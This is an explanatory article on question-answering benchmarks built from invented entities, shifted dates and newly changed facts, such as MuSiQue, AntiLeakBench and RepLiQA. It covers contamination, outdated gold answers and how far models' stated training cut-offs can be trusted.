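# Question-answering benchmarks built on invented entities and shifted dates

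## Why questions about real facts stop measuring what they should

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed list of questions that researchers use to compare language models. Each question has a gold answer, which the benchmark stores as correct. A program checks the model's replies against the gold answers, and the model's score is the average over all the questions. Since 2024, several research groups have built benchmarks about invented people and places, or about real events with the dates shifted, because questions about the real world become worse tests over time, in two ways.

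What a score should measure depends on what the model is given. A closed-book test gives the model a question without supporting documents, so the score measures parametric knowledge, which is what the model retains from training and can use to answer. Other tests supply documents and measure how well the model reads them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first fetches documents from a collection and the model then answers from them, so the score should reflect both fetching and reading. Many RAG tests use multi-hop questions, which a reader can answer only by combining two or more separate facts. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" requires the facts that Sam Nujoma was the first president and that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him.

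In all of these tests, the score depends only on whether the reply matches the gold answer. A model gets the same score whether its answer came from its training data or from the text it was given. A reply is also marked correct if it matches a gold answer that was true in 2017 but no longer is.

### Contamination and stale answers

A question about a real fact can test memory when it is meant to test reading. If a teacher hands out a page on the French Revolution and asks when the Bastille fell, half the class might write 1789 without looking at the page. Language models can likewise answer from memory if their training data contains the test items or the facts that answer them, a problem called contamination. It can happen even if the test never leaks. For example, nearly every model has already been trained on the facts tested by a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia.

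Models can answer many questions in older benchmarks without the documents those questions are supposed to require. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without documents on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and QASC, a collection of school science questions. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 82%, depending on the model and the question set. GPT-5 correctly answered half of the HotpotQA questions and three quarters of the QASC questions.

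The other failure is that gold answers, the ones a benchmark marks as correct, go out of date. This can happen regardless of what the model memorised. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found that the 2023 benchmark SelfAware gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly says India loses the point. They picked out the questions with changeable answers from five popular benchmarks and looked up the current answers on the web. By July 2025, the share of these questions with outdated gold answers ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ, both from 2019. These percentages are rough, because the automatic lookup was about 90% accurate by human check, and they don't describe the whole benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini lost the mark for giving the up-to-date answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions.

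Contamination raises scores, while outdated gold answers penalize models that are right and reward models whose information is as old as the benchmark. Supplying a document does not necessarily help, because documents go out of date too. BoolQ, for example, provides a passage with each question. Jiang and colleagues found that without the passage, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agreed with present-day facts more often than with the gold answers, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passage, it agreed with the gold answers more often, by 12.2 points. The model was arguably right to follow the text it had, but the score then measures reading, and it is a mistake to cite it as a measure of factual accuracy.

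### Which questions escape both problems

A time-insensitive question has the same correct answer whenever someone asks it. A question passes the check in *Shared Doubt* (2026), a paper on estimating how far to trust a model's answers, if its answer would be the same in 2015, 2019 and 2024. Questions about finished events or published books pass. Questions containing "current" or "latest" fail, as do questions about records, populations and office-holders where "current" is only implied.

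Whether a model could have memorised the answer depends partly on its training cut-off, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The stated cut-off is only approximate. In *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo several years of weekly news quizzes without any articles. Its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, although its stated cut-off was December 2023.

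Putting the two properties together gives four kinds of question.

| | A model could have memorised the answer | No model could have memorised the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes over time | What is the most populous country? (China for a long time, now India) | What was yesterday's highest temperature in Oslo? |
| The answer stays the same | When did Napoleon occupy Vienna? (1805) | When did Corvin Drast occupy Brelmark? (1865, according to a document written for the test) |

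The answer to a historical question, such as when Napoleon entered Vienna, doesn't go stale. But because the date is fixed, thousands of books and web pages repeat it, and it probably appears many times in a model's training data. No model can have memorized today's temperature in Oslo, but somebody has to write a new gold answer to that question every morning.

A question about a recent event has a fixed answer that models trained before the event haven't seen, but later models can learn it in training. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses this difference to find out where a model's training data stops. It contains 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered accurately before the news came out. One asks for the date on which the actor Adan Canto died, 8 January 2024, which is too late for the training data of a model with a 2023 cut-off but not for that of later models. Benchmarks that keep switching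 to newer events stay ahead of new models' training data for only some months each time.

A fact stays both fixed and unseen only if it is confined to the test material. Corvin Drast, for example, is a fictional entity, meaning an invented person, place, organisation or event with no real-world counterpart. He will never occupy another city, and no encyclopedia has an article on him. Facts about him stay unseen only while the test material stays out of training data, and publishing the test set puts that at risk.

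### What happened to MuSiQue

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-documented case of this kind of decay, even though its makers tried hard to prevent it. They were responding to HotpotQA, where many supposedly two-step questions had a shortcut, often a single paragraph that gave away the answer. They built about 25,000 questions by joining simple questions from five Wikipedia-based datasets into chains of two to four steps. The Namibia question above is one of them.

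Their standard for a good chain of simple questions was that each step should need both the text and the step before it. A strong trained model should fail to answer each question when it has no documents. It should also fail when it has the documents but the name linking the question to the previous step is blanked out. To enforce this, they trained models on part of the data, tested them on the rest, and removed the question pairs on which the models succeeded too often. For simplicity, they ran the no-document check only on the first question of each pair.

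The measure of success throughout is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision is the share of the words in the reply that also occur in the gold answer. Recall is the share of the words in the gold answer that also occur in the reply. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the gold answer is "President Barack Obama" and the reply is "Barack Obama", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The same reply scores zero on exact match, a stricter measure. Papers usually average F1 over all questions and multiply by 100.

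MuSiQue's design worked in 2021, when a model trained to answer from the question alone scored 4.6 F1 and people who had the paragraphs scored 78.0. Larger models now score much higher without the paragraphs. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 1,000 MuSiQue questions with no documents, and it scored 26.1 F1. F1 includes partial credit, and the exact match score was 17.6%. The best retrieval system in the same experiment raised the model's score to 48.6 F1, so the model reached more than half of the top score without retrieving anything.

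The newer the model, the worse this gets. Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Hi-Q*, repeated the closed-book test with two OpenAI models.

| Model, with no documents | F1 on MuSiQue | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only model of 2021 | 4.6 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.7 | 13.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.1 | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 37.6 | 25.0% |

One of the systems that Trivedi and colleagues trained in 2021 scored 42.3 when given the paragraphs. GPT-5 comes within five points of that score without them.

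Better guessing from the wording, as opposed to recall, probably explains little of the rise. Some questions do have few plausible answers, such as one about the currency of some part of the United Kingdom. But the 2021 question-only model scored very low, even though it had trained on thousands of MuSiQue questions and could exploit any patterns in them. There is also direct evidence of recall. Kim and colleagues noticed that when GPT-5 rewrote the intermediate questions in their system, it often filled in linking names from documents the system had never fetched.

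This undermines the benchmark's main use, which is comparing retrieval systems. In the Llama-3.3-70B experiment, BM25, an old keyword-matching method, placed 43.5% of the needed passages in its top five results, but the final score was only 2.7 points higher than with no documents at all. Perhaps half a chain of evidence is nearly useless, or perhaps the retrieved passages contained facts that the model already had. The score cannot distinguish between these explanations. Kim and colleagues ran their main comparison on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, because a stronger one would answer more from memory. MuSiQue is still widely used. *The Commercial Tax* (2026), a study of retrieval benchmarks, ranks it as the hardest of the widely used multi-hop sets with a fixed document collection.

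### Making a real question safe by hand

One of the longer MuSiQue questions ends with Napoleon occupying the city where Maria Theresa, the Habsburg ruler, died. Its last two steps make a good example to alter, first by changing the names and then the dates.

| Version | Documents | Question | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Maria Theresa died in Vienna in 1780. Napoleon occupied Vienna in 1805. | When did Napoleon occupy the city where Maria Theresa died? | 1805 |
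| New names | Ilsabet Moren died in Brelmark in 1780. Corvin Drast occupied Brelmark in 1805. | When did Corvin Drast occupy the city where Ilsabet Moren died? | 1805 |
| New names, dates moved by 60 years | Ilsabet Moren died in Brelmark in 1840. Corvin Drast occupied Brelmark in 1865. | When did Corvin Drast occupy the city where Ilsabet Moren died? | 1865 |

New names prevent a model from recalling the fact from memory, so it can identify Drast only from the documents. They also prevent disputes over the correct answer. Napoleon's army took Vienna a second time in 1809, and a model that answered the real question with that occupation would be marked wrong for a true statement. Brelmark has no history outside the documents, so no other source can contradict the gold answer or make it outdated.

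Changing the names still leaves the real dates in place, though. Real test documents are longer than two sentences, and a general who makes himself emperor and loses an army in the Russian-style winter of 1812 is easy to recognise under any name. A model that recognises him can correctly answer 1805 without finding the sentence that contains it. A date offset prevents this by adding a fixed amount of time to every date in a text. The order of events and the intervals between them stay the same, but the years no longer match the historical record. Here the offset is 60 years, so 1805 is now the wrong answer.

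The intervals between events stay the same, which keeps the story coherent but leaves a small weakness. The number of years between Moren's death and the occupation would be 25 in all three versions, so a model that recognised Napoleon could still answer a question about it from memory.

Liu and colleagues automated the renaming step, swapping each entity for an invented one of the same type, such as a composer for a composer. Accuracy without documents dropped from the earlier 31–82% to 1–17%. Some of that drop comes from selection, because their procedure also discarded any question that a model answered correctly without documents in any of three tries. Models asked to invent things often use well-known names, and telling a model to write new questions about different entities worked much less well, leaving accuracy at 18–53%.

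With the correct documents supplied, GPT-5 answered about 84% of the original HotpotQA questions but only 43% of the rewritten ones. Memory may have helped on the originals even when the documents were there, or the automatic rewriting may have damaged some of the texts. Both probably contributed, but the published scores are not enough to determine how much each did.

A benchmark can also pair a question about real entities with a version that has the same structure but uses invented ones. The difference between the two scores estimates how much memory contributes.

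Changing names and dates doesn't stop a model from using all of its prior knowledge. In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) distinguish factual knowledge, which is tied to named things (Barack Obama was president from 2009 to 2017), from general knowledge, such as arithmetic or what an election is. Renaming keeps a model from using the first kind. The model still has to understand that cities can be occupied and that 1865 comes after 1840, and a test that also removed general knowledge would be unreadable.

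The method does not measure whether a model's answers about the real world are correct. A model could answer every question about Brelmark correctly and still say that China has more people than India. To check whether a model gives the right dose of a real drug, someone has to ask about that drug and accept that the answer may have been in the training data or that the guidelines may change.

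## Questions built from newly changed facts

A benchmark can also avoid questions a model has memorized the answers to by using real facts that are newer than the model. Such a test doesn't need invented entities like Brelmark, but somebody has to keep finding new facts.

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares two early examples, RealTimeQA and FreshQA, with later benchmarks. RealTimeQA takes about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from the news quizzes of outlets such as CNN. FreshQA keeps the same 600 or so questions, some with a false premise, and people revise the answers as the world changes. Both depend on steady human work, which tends to stop. By 2024, RealTimeQA had received barely any recent updates, according to *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

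Their second complaint was that a new text need not contain a new fact. In OKBench, for example, GPT-4.1 writes questions from the past day's news, but one question from February 2025 asks in which year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed, an operation that took place in 1957. *LLMLagBench* also used a model to draft questions from news articles, and kept only a fifth of about 8,400 drafts after checking them by hand. One rejected question, from an April 2022 article, asked which horse had won the previous year's Grand National.

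### How AntiLeakBench builds a question

Wu and colleagues start from changes in the facts instead of from new articles. Their source is Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. It stores each fact as a claim with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Paris Saint-Germain). Many claims also carry a start time and an end time. A program then works through these steps:

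1. It groups all claims that share a subject and a relation, and sorts each group by start time. Messi's clubs form one such group.
2. It looks for a claim that started after the model's training cut-off and has a different object from the claim before it. Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in 2023 qualifies for a model whose training data ends in 2022. The program skips a player who has gone back to his old club, because the model may know the answer from the first time.
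3. It searches the revision history of the matching Wikipedia article for a version saved after the change. It keeps the article only if the summary names both the subject and the object.
4. It fills in a question template, here "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" The gold answer is the new object with all its aliases, so "Inter Miami" and "Inter Miami CF" both count.

People chose the relations and wrote the templates once, mostly about sport, politics and entertainment. Each later update needs only a new copy of Wikidata.

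For multi-hop questions, the program continues the chain from the new object, for example by asking who coaches the team that Messi plays for, and supplies an article for each link. It can mix in three, five or seven unrelated articles as distractors. The multiple-choice version of the single-hop questions offers the correct answer, the outdated answer, an unrelated answer and "Unknown". Three graduate students checked 200 items and judged about 97% of the gold answers correct.

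Wu and colleagues call the result "strictly contamination-free", which is a little too strong. A start time records when a fact begins to hold, but the news often comes out earlier. One of their questions asks for the spouse of the President of Finland. Alexander Stubb won the election in February 2024 and took office in March, so a model trained on text up to late February could know the answer. In a multi-hop question, only the first link has to be new. Another question asks for the headquarters of Kevin Luckassen's team. The team is UTA Arad and the answer is Arad, so a model that doesn't know about Luckassen's transfer only needs to find the team's name to answer correctly.

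### What the models scored

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024, always supplying the documents and instructing the models to answer from them. Five older models answered questions about changes during 2022, and seven newer models answered questions about changes between May 2023 and August 2024. The table gives exact-match scores for five of the twelve.

| Model | Single-hop, right article only | Single-hop, 7 distractors | Multi-hop, right articles only | Multi-hop, 7 distractors |
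|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B (2022 questions) | 66.8 | 15.3 | 26.0 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 82.7 | 51.8 | 57.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.0 | 55.4 | 82.7 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.5 | 79.2 | 68.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.2 | 84.8 | 71.5 | 70.2 |

Much of the spread comes from the length of the text. In the newer question set, seven distractors raise the average context for a single-hop question from about 7,200 words to about 54,000. Smaller models fail to find the relevant passage in that much text, while GPT-4o's score barely drops. Wordy answers also score poorly on exact match. On the easiest task, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 19.2 on exact match but 66.2 on F1, so it was probably adding extra words to correct answers. The task is much easier with multiple-choice options, and both GPT-4o models averaged 94.7% accuracy on that version.

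Most models did worse on facts that changed after their cut-off, even though the program builds every question in the same way. Vicuna's scores began to fall near September 2022 and GPT-4o-mini's after October 2023, both close to the models' stated cut-offs. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory had inflated the earlier scores.

That is probably part of the explanation, but their multiple-choice data suggest another effect. Over the test period, the share of questions on which Mistral-Nemo chose the correct option fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and the share on which it chose the outdated option rose from 6.4% to 13.3%, even though it was given the right article each time. The model's memory agrees with the article before the cut-off but conflicts with it afterwards, when the remembered answer is out of date. Questions about newly changed facts therefore don't test reading alone, because the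 model has usually learned the old version. For example, a model can recall Messi's club before Inter Miami, but it has no earlier history to recall for Corvin Drast.

### How fresh questions expire

RealTimeQA's quizzes from 2022 have largely stopped testing retrieval for GPT-4 Turbo. Glockner and colleagues, who built a benchmark of invented news called NeoQA, tested the model on RealTimeQA quizzes without giving it articles. The original quizzes ran from June 2022 to January 2024, and the team extended them to September 2024. The model did better on quizzes from before March 2023.

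Even on news from after its cut-off, GPT-4 Turbo scored above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Glockner and colleagues attribute this to common sense, which helps a model rule out implausible options. Li and colleagues found the same on a larger scale, with 2,350 OKBench questions from 22 March 2025. Without any article, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 54.0% correctly, although Google gives its cut-off as August 2024. The 1-billion-parameter version answered 31.1% correctly. Many news stories run for months, so a model that has seen earlier coverage can guess the latest development, and some of the questions concern old facts. A closed-book score above 25% is therefore weak evidence that a model has seen the news it is asked about.

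Most models with about 4 billion parameters or more scored 90% to 95% when given the source article. The article therefore helps a lot while the questions are new, but less as newer models learn the answers.

### Why the stated cut-off is unreliable

A developer who wants fresh questions has to know when the model's training data ends. The stated cut-off is a poor guide because it usually gives the date of the newest material, and most of the data can be much older.

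In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cut-off" for the date of the source version that a model matches best. To find it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions from 2016 to 2023 of 5,000 heavily edited pages and measured the model's perplexity on each version. Perplexity is low when the model predicts the words of a text well, so the effective cut-off is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

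For RedPajamas, a family of open models, the gap was almost four years. Their training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models best matched Wikipedia as it was in mid-2019. Because the training data is public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause of the gap, and they found two.

- Web crawls contain old pages. Model developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected in successive rounds. A round from 2023 still contains copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016.
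- Filters for duplicates miss many near-copies. Two versions of an article that differ only in spacing or citation numbers can both survive, and the old versions pile up.

As a result, more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the RedPajamas data came from versions older than 2023. By contrast, the Pile, an older public collection, contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, which its makers included deliberately, and models trained on the Pile closely matched that month. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without the extra copies, the effective cut-off was earlier.

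The gap persists in newer models. *LLMLagBench* put its dated news questions to several dozen models and used a program to look for dates at which the average score shifts abruptly. It also asked each model for its cut-off.

| Model | Developer's stated cut-off | Model's own answer | Breaks found in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
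| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

Many models' scores drop at two event dates, with partial knowledge of events between them. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. The Lodz team behind the benchmark suggests that a first round of training ended in early 2023 and lighter updates followed. But scores for more than ten models from different companies drop within a few weeks of February 2023, close to where GPT-4 Turbo's quiz scores fell. A shared cause therefore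 seems more likely, either in the models' web data or in how news reached that data. The drop could also be partly due to the questions, if those about later events happen to be harder.

Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. After its last break, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions. A developer can train a model to decline questions about recent events, and a closed-book test doesn't show whether a model declined because of that training or because it didn't know the answer.

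An effective cut-off earlier than the stated one is mostly harmless for a benchmark builder, since the questions are then newer than they need to be. The risk is an effective cut-off later than the stated one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's second break came seven months after its stated cut-off, which suggests that its training data included some later material.

### Measuring how far gold answers have drifted

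Changing facts also cause the other problem, outdated gold answers. The October 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues measured it with three quantities. For each time-sensitive question, let *g* be the gold answer, *m* the model's answer and *w* the answer that is true in the world today. Then

- Dataset Drift Score = the share of questions where *g* ≠ *w*
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = the share where *m* = *w* but *m* ≠ *g*
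- Temporal Alignment Gap = the share where *m* = *w*, minus the share where *m* = *g*

The first is the proportion of stale answers, and the second is the proportion of questions on which a model is marked wrong for an up-to-date answer. In the third, questions where all three answers agree cancel out, leaving the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which a model is marked right for an outdated answer. The gap can therefore be near zero even when many up-to-date answers are marked wrong and many outdated ones are marked right.

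Jiang and colleagues calculated these for eight models, mostly small open ones.

| Benchmark | Year | Stale gold answers, among time-sensitive questions | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

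The alignment gap was positive in 70% of model-benchmark pairs, meaning that the model's answers matched current facts more often than they matched the benchmark's gold answers.

Age alone does not explain the differences. TriviaQA is the oldest of the five but has a much smaller stale share than BoolQ, and SelfAware's answers predate its release because it borrows questions from earlier sets. BoolQ's 64% is also suspiciously high, since its questions have yes-or-no answers and random answers would disagree with the gold answers only half the time. Errors in picking the questions or looking up the present answers probably account for some of that figure.

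A benchmark of newly changed facts is especially exposed to this problem because it selects the kind of facts that change. One question in AntiLeakBench is what position the British politician Leo Docherty holds, and the gold answer is Minister of State for the Armed Forces. His party lost the general election in July 2024, a month before the Wikidata copy that Wu and colleagues used. The question still works as a reading test because the supplied article describes him as the minister, but without the article, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

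### Does a drop after the cut-off prove contamination?

Researchers often use dated questions to detect contamination. If a model does worse on questions from after its cut-off than on similar ones from before, they infer that it was trained on the earlier material. Wu and colleagues reason this way about AntiLeakBench. Inferring contamination from a drop in performance and inferring its absence from no drop are not equally safe.

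Zhang, Dev and colleagues challenged the use of this signal in *Test of Time* (2025), which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. They had the model o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step questions from theorems in mathematics and physics preprints posted between May 2023 and June 2025. The eight models they tested showed no drop, and on average scored 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers posted after their cut-off. Zhang and colleagues can't fully explain the rise, but suspect that recent papers contain more easy results.

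The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing key terms from the same papers' abstracts. The three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cut-off. Three other models, tested on abstracts from an earlier mathematics benchmark, dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Whether scores drop can therefore depend on the form of the question, even when the source material is the same.

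However, this comparison changes the task as well as the wording. Restoring a missing word in an abstract is different from working through a derivation, and remembering the abstract may not help with the derivation however it is worded. Two further experiments are cleaner because the answer stays the same. One used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with release dates, on which GPT-4o and GPT-4 had shown a clear drop. When o4-mini reworded 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked, the clear drop disappeared. The other experiment reworded multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia but left the options unchanged.

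| Model | Change after the cut-off, original wording | Change after the cut-off, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

The Wikipedia result matters most for question-answering benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop, and about two thirds of it remained after rewording. This makes sense because a model that has learned when someone died can use that fact however the question is phrased. Rewording does more to hide a memorised text, such as a contest problem, than a memorised fact.

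Zhang and colleagues also tested whether rewording hides known contamination. They took 40 papers from the public training data of the open model OLMo 2 and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a given answer. Among 10,000 training documents, the source paper ranked as the most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the model-written ones. The sample is small, but the difference is large. Because the model had trained on all 40 papers, the absence of a drop in scores does not show that a benchmark is free of contamination, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it does.

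The opposite inference, from a drop to contamination, is more reliable when the drop occurs at the model's own cut-off. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a study of how memory inflates tests on past events, used 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems to check each model for a drop at its own cut-off and at other models' cut-offs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed a statistically significant effect at their own cut-off (p = 0.023 and 0.017) and none at the others. If the problems had become harder at some point, both models should have dropped at the same date. This is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who also found the drop on the original wording. Together, the two papers suggest that a drop at a model's own cut-off is fairly good evidence of contamination, while a drop at another date, or no drop at all, is weak evidence either way.

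### When a contamination score measures the period

Another way to detect contamination is to use a membership score, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. One common version, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely fifth of the words or word pieces in the text. A text from the training data should contain fewer words to which the model assigns very low probabilities.

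Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tested such scores on 429 statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, from 2000 to 2026. Because OLMo 2's training data is public, they could check whether it contained each document by searching for exact 14-word passages that had not appeared in earlier documents. They found passages from 68% of the documents up to 2021 and from none of those released from 2023 onwards. The latest document with a match was the statement of 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cut-off.

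They report how well a score separates two groups as an AUC, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 means no separation. Min-K% separated statements from minutes well, with an AUC of 0.83. But among documents of the same type and year, it barely separated those they had found in the training data from those they had not, with an AUC of 0.54. The score reflected document type and period, since the committee's language changes over the decades. Someone who uses such a score to compare old and new texts could easily mistake a change of style for contamination.

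The same study found that guessing is also a poor baseline for testing memory. Models had to judge whether US economic growth had been above 2%, given only a quarter and a year. Some small models trained only on text from before a fixed date reached an AUC of 0.64, even though most of the outcomes came after that date, apparently because they had learned general associations between periods and growth. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compare each model with models that cannot know the answers, on the same questions. Seven ordinary open models reached 0.66 to 0.83. Six of them beat a set of small models in which each question went to a version trained only on earlier text, so they probably did remember outcomes. None of the seven clearly beat a small model from the same family with training data up to 2024, so the test does not show how much more the larger models remember.

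### Comparing scores from different months

Automation has made new questions cheap to produce. OKBench generates about 2,000 a day, and writing and checking the 2,350 questions in its 22 March 2025 run cost $4.21. Scores on different sets of questions are still hard to compare. If one model scores 70% on the March questions and a newer one scores 74% on the September questions, the newer model may be better, or September's news may have been easier to guess.

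Scores from small editions are noisy. With 30 questions, as in a week of RealTimeQA, a model whose true accuracy is 60% will often score between about 42% and 78%. With 2,350 independent questions, the range narrows to about two points either side of 60%. However, a larger set does not correct for one month's questions being harder than another's.

Li and colleagues deal with this by giving each edition a signature that records the model that wrote the questions, its settings, the date and a random code. Researchers who cite the signature and share the questions can test their models on the same edition. But an edition that everyone keeps using is a fixed benchmark, and it starts to age as soon as it is released.

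The alternative is to run all the older models again on every new edition. That costs more each time, and it works only while the older models are available. When Zhang and colleagues wanted to repeat the original LiveCodeBench comparison on their reworded problems, they could test only two of the models, because the developers had withdrawn Gemini 1.5 and a DeepSeek model.

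## Human-written documents about invented people and places (RepLiQA)

Developers have to keep replacing questions about recent news, because newer models learn the answers. Invented facts should last longer, since no newspaper will report them, but someone has to write them. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) paid people to do this for *RepLiQA*, a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow with 17,954 documents and 89,770 question-answer pairs. The documents cover 17 categories, including company policies, cybersecurity news, incident reports, neighbourhood stories and regional recipes.

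Monteiro and colleagues wanted to know how well models handle private documents. In a blog post, they give the example of a company's parental leave policy, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

### How the documents and questions came about

ServiceNow hired an unnamed data-annotation company. Over about three months, the company employed 80 to 90 writers and 40 to 50 annotators, all in India. Four kinds of workers handled each document.

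- **Writers** received a topic and produced about 1,000 words of realistic fiction. They used random name generators or altered common names, and searched the web to check that the results matched nobody real. Their instructions also told them to research the topic and verify facts, so the invented events sit among true general statements.
- **Question annotators** wrote five questions per document. They saw only a shortened version that a program had made, which in ten examples kept about 65% of the words. They had to name the subject, as in "Where was John Smith born?", so that a retrieval system could find the right document among thousands.
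- **Answer annotators** saw the whole document. They wrote an answer that began with the most direct piece of information, and copied out the paragraph that supported it.
- **Quality checkers** reviewed the result, with help from grammar and plagiarism software. They rejected 5% to 10% of the samples at first and fewer later.

The question writers saw only shortened versions of the documents so that they would sometimes ask about things the full text doesn't contain. About 20% of the questions turned out to be unanswerable, and their gold answer is "UNANSWERABLE". These questions are a good test because they concern people and events from the document, so a model can't reject them just by noticing an unfamiliar name. However, annotators earned the same for marking a question unanswerable as for writing an answer, so some hasty labels may be wrong.

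### One document and its question

One cybersecurity article, about schools and universities, describes a ransomware attack on Greenfield University on 15 October 2023. One question asks which incident on that date "emphasized the role of insider actions" in security breaches at educational institutions. The gold answer is "The ransomware attack on Greenfield University."

A model that isn't given the article can't know about this attack, but it can guess. Monteiro and colleagues mainly report recall, not F1. The gold answer has five words, not counting "the", and the guess "a ransomware attack on a university" contains four of them, so its recall is 80%.

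There is also a real Greenfield University in Kaduna, Nigeria, although the name was meant to be fictional. Knowing about the real university doesn't help answer a question about an invented attack. Other questions are easier to answer from memory. Without the documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly answered that a banshee is an omen of death and that a fictional Dr. Moreno had noted that lack of sleep raises the risk of depression and anxiety. ServiceNow (2024) overstated the benchmark's protection when it promised a "guarantee" in presentation slides that models cannot rely on training memory.

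### The 2024 experiment

Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 models on the first fifth of the data. They told each model to answer from the document, or to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the document did not contain the answer. For comparison they used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions about real facts, with Wikipedia articles as the documents. All 16 models with published scores on both benchmarks had lower recall on RepLiQA, by 9 to 40 percentage points.

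They also gave six models the questions without the documents. The table shows recall in percent. The RepLiQA scores without documents cover only the answerable questions.

| Model | TriviaQA, with document | TriviaQA, without | RepLiQA, with document | RepLiQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
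| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |
| Mistral Small | 84.3 | 80.9 | 64.4 | 23.2 |

On TriviaQA, three of the six models did better without the article. Monteiro and colleagues suspect that the articles distracted the models. Another possible explanation is that some articles lack the answer, since TriviaQA's makers collected them after the questions existed. When the answer is missing, a model that follows its instructions must reply "UNANSWERABLE". Under either explanation, TriviaQA scores are a poor measure of how well these models read.

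RepLiQA is a much better reading test, because GPT-4o could answer very little without the documents. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 34.7% mostly because its replies were long, rather than because of a leak. Only 8% of the words it wrote matched the gold answers.

### Did the models rely on memory?

Monteiro and colleagues conclude that models tend to rely more on memory than on the documents they receive. Their results show that models could answer TriviaQA questions from memory, but don't show that they did so when they had the article. On RepLiQA, recall rose sharply when the models received the documents, so the models were clearly using them.

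To find out whether a model relies on memory or the document, a test needs cases where the two disagree. In such cases in AntiLeakBench, Mistral-Nemo gave the article's answer about six times as often as the outdated one. *LastingBench* (2025) reports heavier reliance on memory. It reworded questions to contradict the originals but left the texts unchanged, and several models often still gave the original answer. However, that answer was still in the text, so careless reading could produce the same mistake.

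Some of the gap between TriviaQA and RepLiQA might come from a difference in difficulty rather than memory, and part of that difference is in the scoring. TriviaQA answers are usually short names, while many RepLiQA answers are full sentences. The gold answer about Dr. Moreno, for example, has 19 words, not counting "a" and "the", because it repeats the name and the subject of the question before naming the disorders.

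The prompt told models to be as short and direct as possible. A model that answered "It increases the risk of depression and anxiety" would be correct, but its recall would be 26% because it would match only five of the 19 words in the reference answer ("risk", "of", "depression", "and" and "anxiety").

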